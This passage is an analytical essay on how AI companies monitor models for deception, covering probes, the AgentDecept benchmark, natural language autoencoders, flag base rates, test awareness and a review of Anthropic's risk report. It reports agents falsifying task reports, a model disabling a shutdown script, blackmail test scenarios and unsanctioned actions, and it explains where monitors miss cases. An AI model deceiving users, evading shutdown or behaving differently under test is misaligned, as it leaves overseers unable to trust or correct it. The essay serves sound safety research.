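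Scorzato says this applies to all of science. Traditional models have an advantage because they cover many phenomena with a few assumptions, many of which other fields have tested separately. They also usually define their range of use in measurable terms, so a scientist can tell when a case falls outside it. A deep network can have billions of parameters, and nobody can say which details of its training matter. Scorzato therefore holds that a plausible estimate of reliability requires interpretability, in the sense of simple assumptions rather than the ability to follow every step. A climate simulation may run through more steps than anyone could follow, but a manageable set of equations determines them.

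The argument is a reason to trust a good test score less when conditions change, but it seems too strong as a general requirement. Scientists used mercury thermometers long before they had a good theory of heat, and they made them reliable largely by comparing them with each other and with fixed points such as melting ice. They had to assume that ice always melts at the same temperature, which supports Scorzato's point that some assumption always remains, but they could test that assumption without knowing why mercury expands.

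Scorzato cites Duede and agrees that reliability matters less where an independent check follows. Scorzato makes two exceptions: systems that must act in real time, for which a check may be impractical, and tasks in which people need to know how much the system misses. The collision filter is an example of both, and a catalogue used for counting is an example of the second.

Duede could reply that a planted-signal test is an independent check. Duede's rule requires researchers to justify a hypothesis "by means distinct from those used to produce it". The claim that the Robovetter accepts 76.7% of a certain kind of signal meets this rule, because the evidence comes from a separate experiment with known answers. Researchers can then rely on the measured error rates while treating the network's individual verdicts as unproven.

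Duede would have to concede something to make this reply. In the 2022 paper, Duede holds that accuracy on held-out data usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require, and that only transparency can currently make up the shortfall when outputs are treated as findings. Durán and Jongsma, with their reliability indicators, would say that other evidence can do so. Planted signals are better evidence than ordinary held-out data because researchers choose what to vary and can cover rare cases, but researchers must still assume that the planted signals resemble the real ones.

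That assumption is safer for some claims than for others. It is well supported for planets that cross in front of Sun-like stars, because the physics of a shadow is simple, but the catalogue provides little information about an object whose dips have an unexpected shape. No list of planted examples can be complete for a filter that looks for unknown particles. Physicists can announce a new particle if they find it in the recorded collisions and confirm it with further data, whatever made the filter save those collisions. But if they find nothing, they can rule out only the kinds of particle they have shown the filter would keep.

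## Unexplained signals in the oversight of AI systems

Like the collider physicists, an AI company that monitors its own models for deception can rule out only the kinds of deception that it has shown that its monitor would catch.

Most monitoring today relies on text. A company typically has one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it wrote down before acting. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, based on AISI's tests. One worry is that models now do more without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to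 monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers therefore also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. Nobody can detect deception by reading these numbers. If software can, the cue it uses is superhuman and usually unexplained.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from another model's activations. They start with examples whose answers they know, for instance honest and dishonest reports. They run each example through the model and record the activations from one of its layers at every token (a word or part of a word). This gives a long list of numbers, h, for each token. The probe has one weight for each number in the list and computes

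score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where w · h is the weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until dishonest examples score close to 1 and honest ones close to 0. The model itself stays the same throughout. Someone then chooses a cut-off above which a score counts as a flag.

The probe is a logistic regression, the method behind Epic's first sepsis model, and its arithmetic is easy to follow. The cue it uses is still unexplained, because the weights show which activations matter but not what those activations represent. The cue may also be a shortcut. If the dishonest examples happen to be longer or to contain more error messages, the probe may be detecting length or errors instead of dishonesty.

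### AgentDecept

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents doing everyday chores in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. The researchers put the agents under pressure, for example by corrupting a file, limiting how often an agent could query a service, or sending it a message from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

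An AI judge compared each agent's report with the log of what it had seen and done. Across nine models, the share of judged runs that were deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deception was *falsification*, an explicit claim that the log contradicts. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro once used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all.

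To train the probes, the researchers replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its activations. They gave each run the score of its highest-scoring token. They then tested the probes on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained falsification.

The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, better than the liver network's 0.908. With the cut-off set to raise a false alarm on 5% of neutral turns (a turn is one step in a run), it caught all 37 runs with falsification. At 2% it caught only 56.8% of them, and at 1% only 18.9%. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many cases at a strict cut-off, which anyone who monitors a large number of runs has to use.

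The estimates are rough because each is based on only 37 runs. The 56.8% figure represents 21 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 71%, and the 18.9% figure represents seven, with an interval of about 10% to 34%.

It's also unclear what the probe detects. Its input comes from GLM-4.7-Flash reading the transcript, not from the agent that wrote it, so it can't detect anything in the agent's internal representations that left no trace in the text. The probe may also be responding to failure rather than dishonesty. Agents often made false claims after something had gone wrong, so a probe that detected only failed steps could still score well. Runs in which an agent failed and said so would be a good negative control. Gemini 3.8 Flash was both the judge and one of the agents, and any consistent errors in its judgements would affect both the training and test labels.

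### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only the property researchers trained it to detect. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that produces a description in ordinary words, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for.

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the describer, writes a text description of an activation. The third, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the original activation. Nobody knows what an activation means, so nobody can check the description directly. The developers instead measure how close the reconstruction is to the original, and train the describer and reconstructor to bring them closer. The descriptions are poor at first and become more informative with training.

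A good reconstruction shows that the description contains information about the activation, but not that every sentence in it is true, because the reconstructor may ignore a false detail or get close despite it. Anthropic warns that the descriptions do contain invented details, such as a claim that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. People can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than single statements, and try to confirm them by other methods.

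In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and that it has compromising information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs Claude didn't attempt blackmail or write anything about being tested, but the descriptions included lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic then looked for similar signs elsewhere.

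| What Claude was doing | Descriptions suggested it suspected a test |
|---|---|
| A coding test that gives it chances to do damage, such as deleting important files | 16% of the time |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems | 26% of problems |
| Real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, Claude never stated this suspicion in writing.

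The low figure for real conversations works as a negative control, because it shows that the describer doesn't write about tests for every input. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary chats in many ways, and the describer might simply associate neat, self-contained programming problems with tests. Ordinary programming work for customers would be a fairer comparison.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than describing them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers identified an activation pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%, so the pattern affected the model's behaviour. The rate in real use may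 differ, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and may have disturbed other things.

Anthropic also tried the descriptions in an *auditing game*. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to work out the motivation without seeing the training data. With the descriptions, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is a large improvement for someone looking for leads, but the descriptions would be a poor basis for declaring a model free of hidden motivations, since the auditor still missed this one at least 85% of the time.

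### When a flag prompts a closer look

Suppose a company used the falsification probe on 100,000 runs and one run in 1,000 contained falsification. The table treats the false-alarm rates as if they applied to whole runs.

| Out of 100,000 runs | 5% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, flagged | 100 | 57 | 19 |
| Deceptive, missed | 0 | 43 | 81 |
| Honest, flagged | 4,995 | 1,998 | 999 |
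| Share of flags that are right | 2.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

Only about 3% of flags would be correct at the middle cut-off and 2% at the strictest. The strictest cut-off makes flags slightly less reliable here because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detections. In the researchers' sample, where one run in nine contained falsification, nearly four in five flags would have been correct at the middle cut-off.

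The calculation is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per turn but detections per run. Runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark, so an honest run has many chances to set off an alarm. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the middle cut-off would flag 28% of honest runs, and only about one flag in 500 would be right. The share of honest runs flagged is probably lower. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the sample sizes suggest, it can be as high as 0.979 only if that cut-off flags fewer than about 5% of honest runs. At 5%, about one flag in 85 would be right.

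Even weak flags can be useful if checking them takes little effort. Someone can open the log and see whether the agent deleted the emails. If 2.8% of flagged runs contain a false report, a reviewer would check about 36 runs for each one found. That isn't drastically worse than the rate in DULCE, where about one flagged patient in 23 received a diagnosis of advanced liver disease. By the threshold rule, the checks are worthwhile if the benefit of finding one false report outweighs the effort of about 35 wasted checks.

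Companies already tolerate a far higher rate of false alarms when software does the checking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed every flagged transcript, and the search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flags. The scans covered text, not activations, but the same two-stage arrangement would suit a probe, which takes little compute to run on everything. Natural language autoencoders fit better at the second stage, because they generate hundreds of tokens of text for each activation they describe.

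A true flag can also have an innocent explanation. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish its maths problems and comply. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. A developer who had treated the original behaviour as proof of a drive for self-preservation might have retrained or withdrawn the model for the wrong reason.

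As in medicine, stronger responses should require stronger evidence. A cue that is probably wrong in any given case can still justify having a person or a second model look at a log. If the company automatically stopped the agent at every flag, it would interrupt about 2,000 honest runs in the example to stop 57 deceptive ones. That might be acceptable when an agent is about to send a large payment, but hardly when it is tidying a playlist. Before withdrawing a whole model, the company would want evidence that doesn't depend on the probe.

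### When silence counts as evidence of safety

A company might also want to conclude that a model is safe to release because nothing was flagged. This is like using a low score to skip a medical test, and it requires far more proof.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows one way that the absence of an alarm can mislead. The company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from runs that also had internet access. Even a perfect detector would have missed this incident in the first scan, because those transcripts weren't included.

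When deception is rare, the absence of a flag can seem more informative than it is. In the example of 100,000 runs, one run in 1,000 is deceptive before anyone uses the probe. At the middle cut-off, about one unflagged run in 2,300 is deceptive. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the assumption that deception is rare, and nobody has measured how rare the most serious kinds are.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would deceive its developers in some serious way. If a monitor would flag 57% of such models and 2% of harmless ones, and it doesn't flag this one, the chance falls to just under 5%. For the chance to fall to 0.1%, the monitor would have to catch more than 99% of such models. A model that deceived people often would give the monitor many opportunities to catch it, but these help little if the monitor misses the same kind of deception every time.

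Researchers would also need about 300 independent known cases, without a single miss, to be 95% confident that a monitor catches at least 99% of cases. Those known cases would have to resemble the ones people are worried about. The AgentDecept probe caught all 37 cases at its loosest cut-off, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 92%.

Test awareness can also make an absence of warning signs less reliable. Without the work on activations, the 0% rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have been taken as evidence that nothing was wrong. A similar question arose after AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used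 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. If it was awareness, the good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

### Why medical standards transfer only partly

Much of the medical approach carries over. A company can run a probe silently on real work, check a random sample of the runs it didn't flag, and watch for sudden changes in the flag rate. It can also randomise which alerts reach reviewers and compare how many ordinary errors get through to users. Other parts depend on things that overseers of AI systems mostly lack.

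Doctors can usually find out eventually whether a patient had the disease. Researchers can likewise use the log to show that a claim about deleted emails is false, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately judged only what agents reported, not what they intended. Researchers have no such check for the claim that Claude privately suspected a test. They can compare a description with a probe, or change the activations and observe the effect, but agreement between these methods is less conclusive than a biopsy because the methods may be wrong in the same way.

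Since real cases are scarce, researchers rely on planted ones, such as the model with the hidden motivation. Astronomers who plant artificial planets know what a planet's shadow looks like, but nobody knows what the activations of a seriously deceptive model would look like. A model trained to add chocolate to recipes may resemble one only slightly. Anthropic itself calls the auditing game a toy model of misalignment. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception.

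The AI system under observation also changes, whereas hearts stay the same when a hospital buys a new ECG machine. When a company retrains a model, the meaning of its activations may shift, and a probe fitted to the old version may no longer work. The probes in AgentDecept partly avoid this problem because they use activations from a separate model that nobody has to update, but newer agents may still write differently from those in the training examples. A model might also come to behave in ways that its monitors miss. The developer therefore has to validate a probe again after every update, and some companies release new models every few months.

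Researchers can't test an AI monitor by giving it to half the world's AI companies and counting the catastrophes in each group. The Taiwanese researchers could count deaths because people die in hospitals every day, whether or not anyone runs a trial. A thousand test runs without a failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. Even if the tests perfectly resembled real use, there could still be about 3,000 failures in a million real runs.

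Companies can count milder failures and see whether a monitor reduces them. But to apply the result to a catastrophe, they have to assume that the monitor would detect both in the same way. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many existing monitoring techniques as new, and their "efficacy and limits" as poorly understood.

### Whether full understanding could help

If testing can't justify trusting a monitor when it raises no alarm, a full account of how the model works might. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it is of "overriding importance" to work out what models are thinking and how they operate. The usual argument is that a deceptive system could write whatever people want to hear, but its internal processing would be much harder to fake. Some conclude that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

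*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects that conclusion, which its author used to accept. It agrees that tests of outward behaviour are deeply flawed, but objects that people apply a strict standard to those tests and not to interpretability. The auditing game supports this objection, because the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time when reading the model's activations.

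The interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had largely given up aiming for complete accounts of how models work. Its members now choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then try the simplest methods first, including plain prompting. They call near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach", though they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment. Neel Nanda, who led the announcement, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

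One of the team's reasons comes from its work, through much of 2024, on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into many simpler parts in the hope that people can understand each one. The researchers expected a probe built from a few of these parts to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. People who want mechanistic understanding often hope it will protect against distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is now given. This kind of partial understanding gave little protection. The researchers still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't thought to look for.

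Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety now or within about 18 months, partly because the company increasingly needs to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happens. Fully explaining networks has proved difficult, but translating their activations into text is proving workable. In May, Anthropic considered its natural language autoencoders too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. By December, tools that turn activations into text were becoming the basis of its monitors for deployed models. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

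That is roughly the standard for an alarm. A second safeguard can be useful even if it misses a lot, as long as nobody relaxes the first because of it.

Critics think the change gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers measure progress by performance on tasks, they keep the methods that score well rather than those that produce understanding. It singles out natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the model writing the description can invent the thinking that people want to monitor. These objections are serious if an investigator treats a description as proof, but they matter less if the investigator uses it as a lead and then looks for other evidence.

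Others still expect full understanding to be feasible. In the usual view, networks pack several unrelated concepts into one neuron, which makes individual neurons nearly impossible to interpret. The best-known example is an image network's neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence. He blames mostly fixable faults in the design of early networks, along with weak tools for studying them. In one much-studied image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata says people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but presents the overall argument as a working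 hypothesis.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers partial support from language models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons whose role they could interpret and used them to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People who build monitors may therefore have to choose between a readable detector and a more accurate one, the choice on which London and Rudin disagreed. Accuracy probably matters more when an alarm is easy to check.

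Understanding most neurons would not be enough to trust a monitor when it raises no alarm, because harmful behaviour could depend on the remaining neurons or on interactions among many neurons. But if Cammarata is right, researchers could look for such behaviour directly in the network instead of guessing which examples to plant, which would be a real advantage over any track record.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

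Companies already have to decide whether their models are safe enough without fully understanding how they work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, without relying mainly on any one monitor. The company argues that its models probably lack strong hidden capabilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. For the second claim, it cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately tried to train misaligned ones, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

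In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

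The review also has limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although the review appeared without redactions and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. Because Anthropic could have suppressed criticism, the criticism in the review is easier to trust than praise would have been.

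The reviewers reasoned like a doctor who sends a patient home because the suspected illness would be mild, not because a test has ruled it out. That can be a sound decision, but it becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. A company that could no longer argue that its models are too limited to do serious harm would need much better evidence that its monitors work.
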